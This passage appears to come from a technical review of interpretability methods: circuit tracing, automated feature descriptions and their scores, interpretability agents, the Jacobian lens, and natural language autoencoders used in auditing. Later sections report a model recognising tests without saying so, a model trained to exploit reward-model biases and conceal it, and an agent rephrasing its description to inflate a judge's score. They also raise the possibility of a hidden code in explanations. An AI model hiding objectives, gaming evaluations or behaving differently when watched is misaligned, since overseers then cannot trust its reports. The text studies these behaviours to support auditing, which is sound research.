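Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software for drawing these graphs for open models, and by the time of the joint review, users had generated more than 7,000 of them on the website Neuronpedia. According to the review, the small models people could study this way often had less interesting mechanisms than Haiku. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training CLTs takes about 210 GPU-hours for a model with 2 billion parameters and thousands for one with 9 billion. *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides an open library for training CLTs at scale.

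Researchers have since applied the method to other kinds of models and tasks. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) builds graphs for a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model that processes both images and text, and relies on human experts to derive the final circuits. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to group features into supernodes with less human labour.

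*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) traces how models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters handle an agent's memory. The replacement model for the smallest of these matched the original's top token 98.7% of the time, compared with 50% in Anthropic's test, which used different prompts. The paper concludes that a poor replacement can't be the reason it found no circuits for extracting information at that size. But the replacement could produce the same outputs through different computations, so the high match rate doesn't rule this out.

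Long reasoning is much harder to trace. With 235 active features per token, a 50-token prompt has about 12,000 feature nodes. A 5,000-token prompt would have about 1.2 million, with 10,000 times as many possible links between nodes. Each graph also explains only one output token. If a model wrote 5,000 tokens of reasoning and each graph took an hour to read, reading them all would take one person two to three years of full-time work. The joint review lists graphs over thousands of tokens as an open question, including whether most of the important computation would happen at a few tokens.

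For now, one way to study a long exchange is to shorten it. Shabalin and Piotrowski studied why Gemma 3 27B shows distress when a user repeatedly rejects its answers to impossible arithmetic puzzles. To save tokens, they condensed the three-turn conversation into a single short prompt and used steering to bring out the distress. They built a graph from neurons and asked Claude Haiku to keep those related to apology and distress. The graph contained readable neurons for both, which is encouraging in a model of this size. But because Haiku selected the neurons for that meaning, the graph can't show whether others mattered more. And because the conversation was condensed, it can't show whether the same neurons would matter in the full version.

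## Describing a part in words and testing the description

Rankings, circuits and graphs identify features by number, so someone still has to work out what each feature represents. A person can do this for one pruned graph, but for whole dictionaries researchers mostly have language models write and score the descriptions. Some researchers now train models to describe activations directly.

### From activating texts to a score

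A program first runs the model over a large sample of text and saves the passages that activate the feature most. A language model, the describer, reads these passages and proposes a one- or two-sentence description. Then a judge, often the same language model, uses the description to predict where the feature will be active in new passages. Delphi, from the research group EleutherAI, is a widely used version of this pipeline.

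Researchers score descriptions in several ways, and score the features themselves for sensitivity.

| Score | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | A judge predicts the feature's activation at every token | Correlation between predicted and real activations |
| Detection | A judge picks out the passages that activate the feature | How well it separates them from other passages |
| Fuzzing | A judge decides whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature | How often it is right |
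| Generation | A writer uses the description to produce new passages | Share of passages that activate the feature |
| Intervention | An experimenter steers with the feature or removes it | How far the output changes as the description predicts |
| Sensitivity | A writer imitates activating passages without seeing a description | Share of imitations that activate the feature |

Detection takes less compute than simulation because the judge gives one answer per passage instead of one per token. EleutherAI draws the activating passages from the whole range of activation strengths, not just the top, and mixes them with random text.

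A description can score well when a judge uses it to detect activating passages and badly when a writer uses it to produce them. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examined a feature in Qwen3-4B that Neuronpedia described as English negative contractions with "n't". The feature was active on "can't" but not on "won't" or "don't". Suppose "can't" is its only trigger, and one random passage in twenty contains some other negative contraction. A judge using Neuronpedia's description would accept every activating passage and only 5% of the random ones, so the description would score very well on detection. But if a writer used it to produce ten passages, each with a different negative contraction, only the one with "can't" would activate the feature.

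Now suppose the description is "the phrase 'I can't'". Every passage the writer produces will activate the feature, so the generation score is 100%. But if only 30% of the feature's activating passages have "I" before "can't", the judge will miss the other 70%. You can use detection against random text to find descriptions that are too narrow and generation to find those that are too broad.

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) points out a different weakness of fuzzing, which is that it can give a high score to a description that is too broad. If a feature is active on "so" only in "so far", the description "the word 'so'" is enough to tell correctly marked passages from passages with some other word marked. The same description does worse on detection, because many passages contain "so" without activating the feature.

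None of these text-based scores tests what the feature does to the output. Tan, He and colleagues (2026), in *SAEScientist-Bench*, measure this with

$$S = 25\,\max\big(0,\; r_{\text{feature}} - \max(r_{\text{none}},\, r_{\text{control}})\big)$$

where each $r$ is a judge's average rating, from 0 to 4, of how strongly the model's output expresses the concept. $r_{\text{feature}}$ is the rating with the feature added, $r_{\text{none}}$ without steering, and $r_{\text{control}}$ with a random direction of the same length added. The factor of 25 puts the score on a scale from 0 to 100. Ratings of 2.6, 0.2 and 0.4 give a score of 55.

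A description that is right about a feature's effect on the output can still score poorly on detection. Parkhamchuk and Payne, in a project for the SPAR research programme, had human experts describe features of Gemma-2-2B. The experts found that one feature anticipates a next token related to applications, but their description scored 55% on detection. Delphi's description, which covered only the text that activates the feature, scored 85.5%.

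### Features that miss their own concept

A feature for harmful requests might be active on some harmful requests and inactive on similar ones. Reading the texts that activate it can't reveal this, because they leave out the cases it missed. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for this by giving GPT-4.1 mini 15 activating passages for each feature and asking for ten new ones like them. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the ten that activate it. They left out descriptions of the feature so that a bad description couldn't make a sensitive feature look insensitive. In early trials, adding automated descriptions made the new passages less likely to activate the feature, apparently because the descriptions were too general.

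The method depends on the new passages resembling the old ones. To check this, Tian and colleagues mixed 62 passages that had failed to activate the feature with controls and had people rate them all unlabelled. The raters judged 79% of the 62 passages indistinguishable from the feature's activating texts, compared with 83% of real activating texts.

In a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the tested features had an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9. Only 82 of these (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. Parkhamchuk and Payne therefore misstate the result when they cite this work as finding that most interpretable features have poor sensitivity. Some of the 82 may have scored low by chance, since a feature that responds to 80% of suitable passages would activate on five or fewer out of ten about 3% of the time. Chance is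 a poor explanation for the 23 lowest scores.

Average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 in dictionaries of about 65,000 features, and between 0.85 and 0.87 in those with a million. It also fell as dictionary size increased in all seven types of SAE that Tian and colleagues tested. Absorption would produce this pattern, since a larger dictionary has more specific features that can activate in place of the general ones.

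These averages leave out most features in the largest dictionaries. Tian and colleagues excluded features too rare to supply 15 examples in 2 million tokens, and features that often stopped responding when the passage was cut to ten tokens on either side of the activating one. These filters removed 51% of features in the smaller dictionaries and 79% in the largest. Nobody knows how sensitive the excluded features are, and a safety audit may well depend on features that are rare or need a long context.

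### Scores that change with the sample

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, checked whether a feature gets the same score twice. They scored about 250 features in each of two models, changing one part of the pipeline at a time, and calculated

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

This is the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features. At 1, every feature keeps its score when the pipeline changes. Near 0, the scores say almost nothing about which features have better descriptions. These are the results for Apertus-8B, the larger model:

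| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the text | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| Random draw of examples | −0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Model that writes the description | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| Wording of the description | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.27 |

Averages over all the features were much steadier than the scores of individual features. In the smaller model, Pythia-160M, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four sources of text. But on simulation and detection, the ten highest-scoring features on one random draw overlapped with the ten highest on another about as much as expected by chance. A low intraclass correlation can also mean that the features differ little in quality, which may partly explain why the rankings were unstable. Either way, a high description score in a single run is not a good reason to choose a feature.

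### Agents that revise their descriptions

A model that describes a feature in one shot gets no test results, so it can't correct a description that fails on "won't". An interpretability agent is a language model with tools for running experiments, so it can write such a test, check the activation and revise the description. Han and colleagues' system, SAGE, used GPT-5 to propose four descriptions per feature and test each of them this way. At one layer of GPT-OSS-20B, its descriptions had a generation score of 0.67, compared with 0.12 for Neuronpedia's. Their score for predicting activations was 0.68, compared with 0.52. The larger gain in generation score is partly due to SAGE's method, which revises descriptions by writing text and checking whether the text activates the feature. The generation score is measured in the same way. Each layer's result comes from only ten features.

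In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (May 2026) added an earlier step, finding the feature to describe. Their system, InterpAgent, has one loop for finding features and another for describing them. They tested it mainly on SAE features in the Gemma 2 models.

To discover features, a user asks for those related to a topic such as Spanish. The agent assembles prompts in labelled groups and records every feature's activation on every prompt. It clusters prompts with similar activations, then uses a rank-sum test to find features that are more active in one group than in the others. It corrects for the thousands of tests and discards features with a small effect size, measured by Cohen's $d$, the difference in average activation divided by the pooled standard deviation. A language model then screens the remaining candidates.

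This last step removes most of the candidates. The language model kept 6 of the 3,394 candidates that the statistics produced for Semitic languages, and 30 of the 753 for Germanic languages. The features it kept were significantly more active on matching prompts than on random ones, but this is weak confirmation, because the search had selected them for a difference of that kind.

A better test used a small transformer trained on Python code, in which other researchers had already identified four neurons involved in closing quotation marks. InterpAgent found two of them. One of the neurons it missed is active on both single and double quotes, so comparing single-quote prompts with double-quote prompts couldn't reveal it. The neurons the agent finds therefore depend on how someone groups the prompts, much as patching results depend on the choice of corrupted prompt.

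The description loop starts from a one-shot description. The agent writes 12 passages that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that shouldn't, and runs them through the model. It ranks the competing descriptions on seven measures, including detection, fuzzing and Cohen's $d$, and averages the ranks. It then revises the best description to address its weakest points. If two descriptions with different meanings both do well, it reports that the feature may have more than one meaning.

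Marin-Llobet and Ferrando ran up to four revisions per feature and counted how often the one-shot description still ranked first.

| Model writing the descriptions | Features | One-shot description best | A revision best |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1,600 | 36.6% | 63.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 300 | 20.8% | 79.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60 | 16.7% | 83.3% |
| Expected if all five are equally good | | 20% | 80% |

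They conclude that revision consistently beats the one-shot description. But with four revisions against one original, a revision would come first 80% of the time by chance if all five were equally good. Gemini's result is almost exactly that, and Claude's differs from it by two features out of 60. With GPT-4o mini, the original came first nearly twice as often as expected by chance, so the typical revision was worse. Choosing the best of five descriptions may still be better than having only one. To show that the experiments help, InterpAgent would have to beat the best of five one-shot descriptions.

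The individual cases are more persuasive, though they also show how noisy the measures are. One feature's original description mentioned knowledge of technology and troubleshooting but not that the text was in informal French. All four revisions included the French, but two of them, with almost the same meaning, had Cohen's $d$ values of 2.24 and −0.72. The agent writes new test passages for each description, and 24 passages seem too few to choose between similar wordings.

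In a safety example, the agent found a direction related to explosives in Gemma-2-2B. Steering strongly against it reduced the chat version's refusal of one hazardous prompt without affecting its refusal of an unrelated illicit request. This usefully shows how to go from a question to an intervention, but the evidence comes from a handful of prompts.

Parkhamchuk and Payne compared an agent with Delphi on 27 features. Averaged over three scores, the agent got 81.6% and Delphi 83.8%. Human experts, who could also test prompts and steer the model, got 67.6%. For one feature, Delphi's description, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection. The experts' description, which added that the feature also responds to "thus far" and "to date", scored 59%.

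The experts' low scores seem more likely to come from the judge than from messy features, though Parkhamchuk and Payne see them as weak evidence that messy features limit every method's scores. One expert description held up in manual testing but scored 30.5% on detection, which is below chance. If the feature were just messy, the judge should have been closer to guessing and scored near chance. A score this far below chance suggests that the judge misapplied the description. Rewarding an agent based on the judge's scores also gives it the wrong incentive. On one feature, the agent rephrased its description 45 times without running any more experiments, and gained two percentage points.

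### Agents that run a whole investigation

Tan and colleagues (September 2026) gave ten agents a concept and asked them to find the best feature for it among 131,072 in one layer of Gemma-2-9B-IT. The agents could write any text and see which features responded. Experts chose a reference feature for each of the 20 concepts.

| | Best agent's score | Expert features |
|---|---|---|
| Separating the concept from similar text | 92.9 (Kimi K3) | 98.9 |
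| Steering | 31.5 (Grok 4.6) | 57.8 |
| Overall | 65.8 (Kimi K3) | 85.6 |

The agents did much worse at steering, but they had no steering tool during the search and had to choose features by their activations alone. Arad and colleagues had already found that features that activate on a concept often don't steer the model towards it. The result shows that an agent needs to test interventions, but not how well it would do so.

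Missing tools did not cause all of the mistakes. When looking for a Portuguese feature, Claude Opus 5 wrote the same sentence in Portuguese, Spanish and English, then submitted a feature that activated more strongly on the English (4.50) than on the Portuguese (3.81). The same model did well when looking for a cat feature. It tested a promising feature on "copycat" and "catalytic converter", saw that it was responding to the letters "cat", and rejected it.

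Khan, Kohli and colleagues (*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, 2026) gave agents a circuit and asked what each part does. They used 84 small transformers built to carry out known programs, so the right answers were known. Their agent, HyVE, observes a component, proposes a role for it and tests the proposal with an intervention, up to three times.

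The best underlying model chose the right one of five role labels for 79% of components, compared with 44% for always choosing the most common label. The best score for written descriptions of the components was only 0.59 out of 1. Most failures occurred during testing. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest experiments, but 48% of its code runs failed. Claude Sonnet 4.6's code ran 93% of the time, but its experiments often didn't test the whole claim. Skipping the tests lowered accuracy on the circuit's overall task by 1 to 14 percentage points, depending on the model.

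Success on these small circuits didn't carry over reliably to a real model. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the best descriptions on the benchmark, but it got only one of ten components right in an arithmetic circuit from Llama-3-8B, while Claude got eight right. Gemini often mistook a component that correlated with the answer for a cause of it.

### When the describer and the judge make the same mistake

If the describer and judge are the same model, or closely related ones, a vague description can score well because both interpret it the same way. Khan and colleagues guarded against this by using judges from two companies and keeping the lower score. They also compared these scores with human ratings of 68 component descriptions and found substantial agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

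Using different companies' models to write and judge descriptions doesn't help with mistakes that all the models tend to make. Delphi described one of Parkhamchuk and Payne's features as detecting short substrings, but the feature responds to tokens ending in "u". Language models read tokens rather than letters, so a second company's judge could easily miss the pattern too.

Models from different companies are also trained on the same papers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash et al., 2026) tested an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1. GPT-5 judged the agent's explanations of six circuits by comparing them with published ones. Claude could list the heads in the Mary circuit and their roles without running any experiments, and GPT-5 also showed signs of having memorised them. Although the agent averaged 14 tool calls per component, it did no better overall than a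 single call to Claude with a fixed set of experimental results.

Haklay and colleagues tested whether Claude was using the evidence at all by mixing its experimental results with shuffled ones. Accuracy on the Mary circuit fell sharply once shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, so memory can't fully explain Claude's accuracy. With smaller shares of shuffled results, accuracy hardly fell, either because the pattern was still detectable or because Claude was partly relying on memory.

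Published descriptions can also be wrong. Earlier researchers had labelled one attention head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", but on 150 ordinary texts it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time.

Haklay and colleagues therefore propose a check that needs neither a judge nor a published answer. If an agent claims that two attention heads do the same job, an experimenter can swap their weights and measure how much the model's predictions change. They separately swap the weights that control where the heads attend and the weights that control what they copy. On average, the agent's groupings were more coherent than random ones but less so than those of human experts. This tests whether the agent has grouped the right heads together, but not whether it has described the group correctly.

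Generation and intervention tests also rely less on a judge, because they measure whether a feature activates or an answer changes in the model under study. But a language model that writes the test passages may still leave out cases that would refute its own description.

### The cost of a full dictionary

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando measured the cost of describing a feature with GPT-4o mini. A one-shot description used 727 tokens and cost $0.0002. InterpAgent made 13 calls, used 16,867 tokens, cost $0.0061 and took almost three minutes. They project that InterpAgent would cost $0.124 per feature with GPT-5.4, but their projection for GPT-4o mini is $0.002, about a third of what they measured. Correcting for this underestimate raises the GPT-5.4 figure to roughly $0.41. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent, which used Claude Haiku 4.5, cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature.

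| Method | 131,072 features | 1 million features | 30 million features |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot, GPT-4o mini | $26 | $200 | $6,000 |
| InterpAgent, GPT-4o mini | $800 | $6,100 | $183,000 |
| InterpAgent, GPT-5.4 (corrected estimate) | $54,000 | $410,000 | $12 million |
| Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent | $51,000–$223,000 | $390,000–$1.7 million | $12–51 million |

The dictionary that Anthropic trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features. Running InterpAgent on all of them would use about 500 billion tokens and take two months, processing 1,000 features at a time. A large company could afford this, but it would have to pay again whenever it retrained the dictionary, because many of the features would be different.

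Human checking would be harder to scale. One person spending two minutes on each description would need 50,000 hours, or nearly 30 years of full-time work, to review 5% of 30 million. It is far cheaper to describe every feature once and use agents only on those that seem to affect the behaviour in question. For a shortlist of 1,000, like the one OpenAI used to study misalignment, even the most expensive agent in the table would cost no more than $1,700.

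## Reading a model's internal state without a list of parts

Some researchers translate activations directly into words to avoid the work of describing a dictionary. The Jacobian lens turns an activation into a ranked list of words, natural language autoencoders turn it into a few short paragraphs, and activation oracles answer questions about it. Anyone can read the results, but none of these methods identifies the units that produced the activation, and the longer texts can contain made-up claims.

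### The Jacobian lens

Researchers can apply the logit lens to an activation as well as to a feature's direction, treating the activation as if the model had stopped at that activation's layer. This works poorly in early layers because later layers still transform the activation. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) corrects for those later layers with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens.

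A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. Here, each entry is the rate at which one number in the final residual stream changes when one number in the stream at layer $\ell$ changes slightly. The J-lens uses the average of many such tables:

$$J_\ell = \Big\langle \frac{\partial\, h_L(t')}{\partial\, h_\ell(t)} \Big\rangle_{t' \ge t}$$

Here $h_L$ is the final residual stream, and the angle brackets stand for an average over 1,000 prompts of ordinary text, over every token position $t$, and over every position $t'$ from there to the end of the prompt. This gives one square matrix per layer. To read an activation, a researcher multiplies it by the matrix and then applies the model's own last steps:

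$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\, \mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

$W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. The result is a score for every token in the vocabulary, and researchers usually look at the top few.

Averaging shrinks effects that occur in only a few contexts. Suppose a direction stands for spiders. It raises the logit of "8" by 3 in questions about legs, which make up one context in a hundred, and raises the logit of "spider" by 1 in half of all contexts. The average effects are 0.03 and 0.5, so the lens shows "spider". The lens lists what an activation tends to make the model say across contexts, though not necessarily as the next word. The tuned lens, an older method that trains a matrix for each layer to match the model's actual output, tends to show the answer rather than intermediate ideas like "spider".

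### Evidence that the words take part in reasoning

Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the J-lens shows it in the middle layers. To test whether the model was using it, Gurnee and colleagues measured how far the activation extended along the J-lens vectors for "spider" and "ant", which are the directions that raise each word's score. When they swapped the two amounts and left everything else unchanged, the model answered "6".

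On 50 questions of this kind, the swap made the matching new answer the model's top choice in 70% of trials for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for Haiku 4.5. Swapping the animals took effect earlier than swapping the answers directly, by about 17% of the model's depth. This is evidence that the swap does change the animal. If it changed only the answer, because the "spider" vector contained some of "8", both swaps should work at the same layers.

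Gurnee and colleagues also checked whether any other direction related to the concept would have worked equally well. Without using the lens, they built a vector for each hidden concept by averaging activations from prompts that imply it. They split this vector into its best approximation as a positively weighted sum of 25 J-lens vectors, and the remainder. The approximation held only 10–15% of the concept vector's variance. They call the set of activations that a few J-lens vectors can form in this way the J-space. They then repeated the swaps on 90 questions.

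| What they swapped | Answer changed to match |
|---|---|
| The J-lens vectors of the two words | 60% |
| The J-space part of the concept vectors | 61% |
| The rest of the concept vectors | 28% |
| The rest, with the concept's J-space part held at its original value | 6% |

The small part inside the J-space produced most of the effect, and the rest acted mostly through the J-space in later layers. A method that judges directions by how much variance they explain would have rated the small part as less important than the rest.

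Broader ablations are consistent with this. When the researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at every token, except those for words the model was about to say, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero in the heaviest version. Performance hardly changed on multiple-choice knowledge questions and sentiment classification. Accuracy on arithmetic word problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps, as one would expect if the J-space holds steps the model hasn't written down.

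### Words without effects, and computation without words

A word may appear in the readout even when the model's current task doesn't depend on it. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages, and the language's name appeared in the readout about equally often whatever they asked the model to do. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the answer when they asked for the language or for a famous author who wrote in it. But when they asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish after the swap. The readout alone could not have shown which of these tasks depended on the word.

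The J-lens can also fail in the opposite way, by missing information that the model uses. To continue a text with lines of even width, the model has to track each line's length. But no numbers appeared in the readout while it did this, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the line's length, numbers appeared and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. The basic lens also has no single entry for a concept whose name takes several tokens.

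Findings about the J-space don't necessarily apply to every word near the top of a readout. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) compares a concept's rank in the readout with its weight in the sparse combination that defines the J-space, and finds a correlation of only 0.24. The weight was exactly zero in 90.9% of activations. This limits how high the correlation could be, but it also means a word can rank well without being in the J-space. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, analyse the lens mathematically and find that it mostly predicts concepts over a short horizon. The lens may therefore be less suited to finding a plan that the model will act on much later.

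Small models may be unsuitable as well. The LessWrong post *J-Lens* describes a failed replication on GPT-2, where the logit lens beat the J-lens at all 11 layers tested. Fitting the J-lens on 150 text sequences instead of 30 made little difference. The result doesn't invalidate the swap experiments, because 150 sequences is still far fewer than 1,000 and GPT-2 is far smaller than any Claude model. But it is a good reason to compare a J-lens with the logit lens before relying on it in a new model.

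### Cleaner readouts from the R-lens and the J++ lens

In roughly the first third of a model, J-lens readouts are mostly noise, either because the early layers hold nothing that can be put into words or because the lens fails to find what is there. *R-lens*, a follow-up by other researchers, gives good evidence for the second explanation. Computing a Jacobian for an early layer requires backpropagating through nearly the whole network, and errors can build up along the way.

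The R-lens is the same average, computed with a modified backward pass. The modifications come from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for tracing an output back to its inputs. Its rules treat the divisor in a normalisation step as a constant and replace the slope of the MLP's nonlinear function with the ratio of its output to its input. When an MLP multiplies two signals, the rules split the credit between the signals. For $3 \times 4 = 12$, multiplying each input by its gradient credits each with 12, a total of 24, while the R-lens credits each with 6. These changes don't alter the model's output, and they add almost no computation.

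The tests used prompts with a known hidden concept, such as the middle step of a two-step question, the correct form of a misspelled word or the rhyme for an unfinished couplet. The score was how often the concept was among the top ten words, averaged over layers. The R-lens had no advantage in the smallest ordinary model or the smallest mixture-of-experts model. It did better in all the others, with the largest gain in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. Individual prompts show how much earlier some concepts appeared:

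| Token read | Hidden concept | First layer, R-lens | First layer, J-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sushi" | Japan | 2 | 14 |
| "Jordan" (Michael) | basketball | 4 | 20 |
| "aganst" | against | 4 | never |

An earlier readout isn't always better, because "sushi" and "Japan" occur together so often that a readout at layer 2 could reflect a word association instead of a step towards the answer. An ablation test makes the word association explanation less likely. On 30 two-step questions, removing the R-lens direction for the hidden concept lowered accuracy much more than removing the J-lens or logit lens direction did, except in two of the smaller mixture-of-experts models when the ablation was confined to the first half of the layers.

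Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) added the J++ lens in *Circuits Updates* in October. The J-lens gives every token position equal weight, although some contribute very noisy gradients. The J++ lens sorts a layer's activations into clusters, computes a separate Jacobian for each cluster and combines the Jacobians with learned weights. These weights mostly discard clusters that give poor readouts. The J++ lens also uses the R-lens's backward pass and filters out spurious words. The result is still one matrix per layer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that it finds hidden intermediate steps more reliably than either predecessor, but their short update gives no figures.

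A drawback of the learned weights is that they require labels, which the J-lens does not. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) explains that the weights come from tasks with a labelled middle step, such as "heart" in a question about how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has. A lens tuned to show the steps that people expect will do well on tests of expected steps, but it might not improve as much on steps that nobody anticipated.

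### From an activation to a paragraph and back

A list of words can't easily express a thought such as "the user is a Russian speaker writing in English". Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, published a method in May that can. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one token's embedding and writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor reads only the explanation and tries to produce the original activation. If $z$ is the explanation and $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ the reconstruction, training minimises

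$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\|^2, \qquad \mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar h\|^2}$$

The fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 0 for a reconstructor that always returns the average activation $\bar h$ and 1 for a perfect one.

The reconstructor is trained by ordinary regression. Gradients don't pass through a choice of words, so the verbalizer is trained by reinforcement learning instead. In the versions for open models, it writes several explanations of the same activation. If their reconstructions have errors of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, training makes explanations like the third more likely, without any check that the third is true.

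This objective doesn't require readable English. In early experiments that started from plain copies of the model, some runs drifted into garbled text while reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which they asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" where a text breaks off. This initial training gives an FVE of 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning raises it to 0.6–0.8. They accept that the summaries introduce unknown biases, and their style persists to the end of training.

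The two copies could also have developed a private code inside normal-looking prose. To test for one, the researchers paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

They also measured how informative the explanations were in five settings where they knew what the activation should contain. Scores rose as the NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were trained, though sometimes only a little. The Opus NLA, for example, went from 83% to 86% on a classification test. A language model that read the original text would probably do well on all five tests, so although the results show that training makes the explanations more informative, they don't show that the explanations contain anything a reader of the text would miss.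 The Opus NLA had the lowest FVE of the three but the best scores on four of the five tests, so FVE is a doubtful way to compare NLAs for different models.

### Findings from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs while checking Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one Russian case, the explanations referred to Russian well before the prompt mentioned vodka, and replacing "vodka" with "champagne" didn't stop the model from answering in Russian. Five transcripts with five different languages followed the same pattern. The auditors suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and later found some. This is the most convincing of the audit's findings, because the explanations led to training examples that anyone could check without an NLA.

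In another case, the auditors rigged a calculation tool to return 492 for a problem whose answer is 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool. An attribution graph supported this, since features for numbers ending in 91 were active before the call, and the model attended to them more strongly than to the tool's result. The explanations referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the model registered the mismatch rather than planning to deceive.

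The audit's most discussed finding is that the model can recognise a test without saying so. The researchers took 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as showing awareness if the explanation for any of them referred to an evaluation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports rates of 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding, 26% for the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and under 1% for ordinary conversations with users who had agreed to share them. On the destructive-actions test, the model never voiced any suspicion that it was being tested.

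The contrast between tests and real use is informative, but the percentages themselves mean little because they depend on how many tokens are sampled. If each explanation had an independent 0.6% chance of mentioning testing, 26% of transcripts would have at least one mention with 50 tokens sampled, and 45% would with 100. The method can also miss awareness that is explicit in the transcript. On a blackmail test, it found less awareness than the transcripts contained, partly because few of the 50 tokens came from the relevant passage. Even the explanations for tokens next to the explicit suspicion didn't mention it.

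A harder problem is that the verbalizer is itself a language model that can recognise benchmarks. If an activation contains signs of a programming exercise, the verbalizer might infer that the prompt is a test rather than read this from the activation. Measured awareness fell or stayed level in all eleven evaluations when the researchers made the prompts more realistic, but the same would have happened if the verbalizer were guessing. Steering gives better evidence. Measured awareness fell when the researchers subtracted a direction linked to being tested from the studied model's activations, so the reports depend at least partly on something that model represents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare conditions.

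### An automated audit against baselines

They also tested whether NLAs help an AI agent investigate a model with a planted objective. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose training data included a fictitious Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded if it discovered that the target had learned that its odd habits were reward-model biases.

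Anthropic reports that agents without access to the training data won 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time with other interpretability tools. SAEs found features for single habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that connected them. The NLA's explanations sometimes named the Oxford study, even though the NLA's training text never mentioned it. The verbalizer began as a copy of the target, so its weights already contained information about the study.

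The improvement is large in relative terms, but at these rates five attempts would produce at least one correct report only about half the time, and in a real audit nobody would know which report was correct. NLAs didn't help agents find significantly more of the individual habits. The researchers had placed the NLA just before the model's midpoint, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. An NLA placed two-thirds of the way through never mentioned reward models. An auditor who doesn't know what is hidden can't choose the layer that way, and might have to train several NLAs. Searching the data was sometimes much easier. Agents that could search only the pretraining text often found the fictitious study almost at once, and the NLA didn't help them.

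### Asking about an activation

An auditor often has a specific question that an NLA's explanation may not address. An activation oracle is a model fine-tuned to answer questions about an activation, such as "What language is this text in?" Training it requires activations with known answers. In one common dataset, the answers come from an instruction earlier in the conversation. If the instruction tells the assistant to talk about quantum mechanics, the researchers know what an activation from the reply should contain. Relying on known answers limits the training to properties that someone can set up in advance.

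The question can bias an oracle's answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained several oracles from Opus 4.6 and found that simple rewording moved their scores by 10% in either direction. When asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle produced an unfounded theory about memorable brand names. If the auditors had asked an oracle whether Opus represented the user as Russian, the question alone could have prompted a "yes". The NLA's output included the idea without such a prompt, so it is better evidence.

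An oracle worked better when its training started from an NLA's verbalizer rather than from the unmodified model. But more reinforcement learning on reconstruction didn't reliably help. First training the model to reproduce the last few tokens before the activation was simpler, often worked as well, and took less compute. For a known yes-or-no property with labelled examples, a linear probe has less capacity than an oracle to invent an answer.

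### When the explanation is invented

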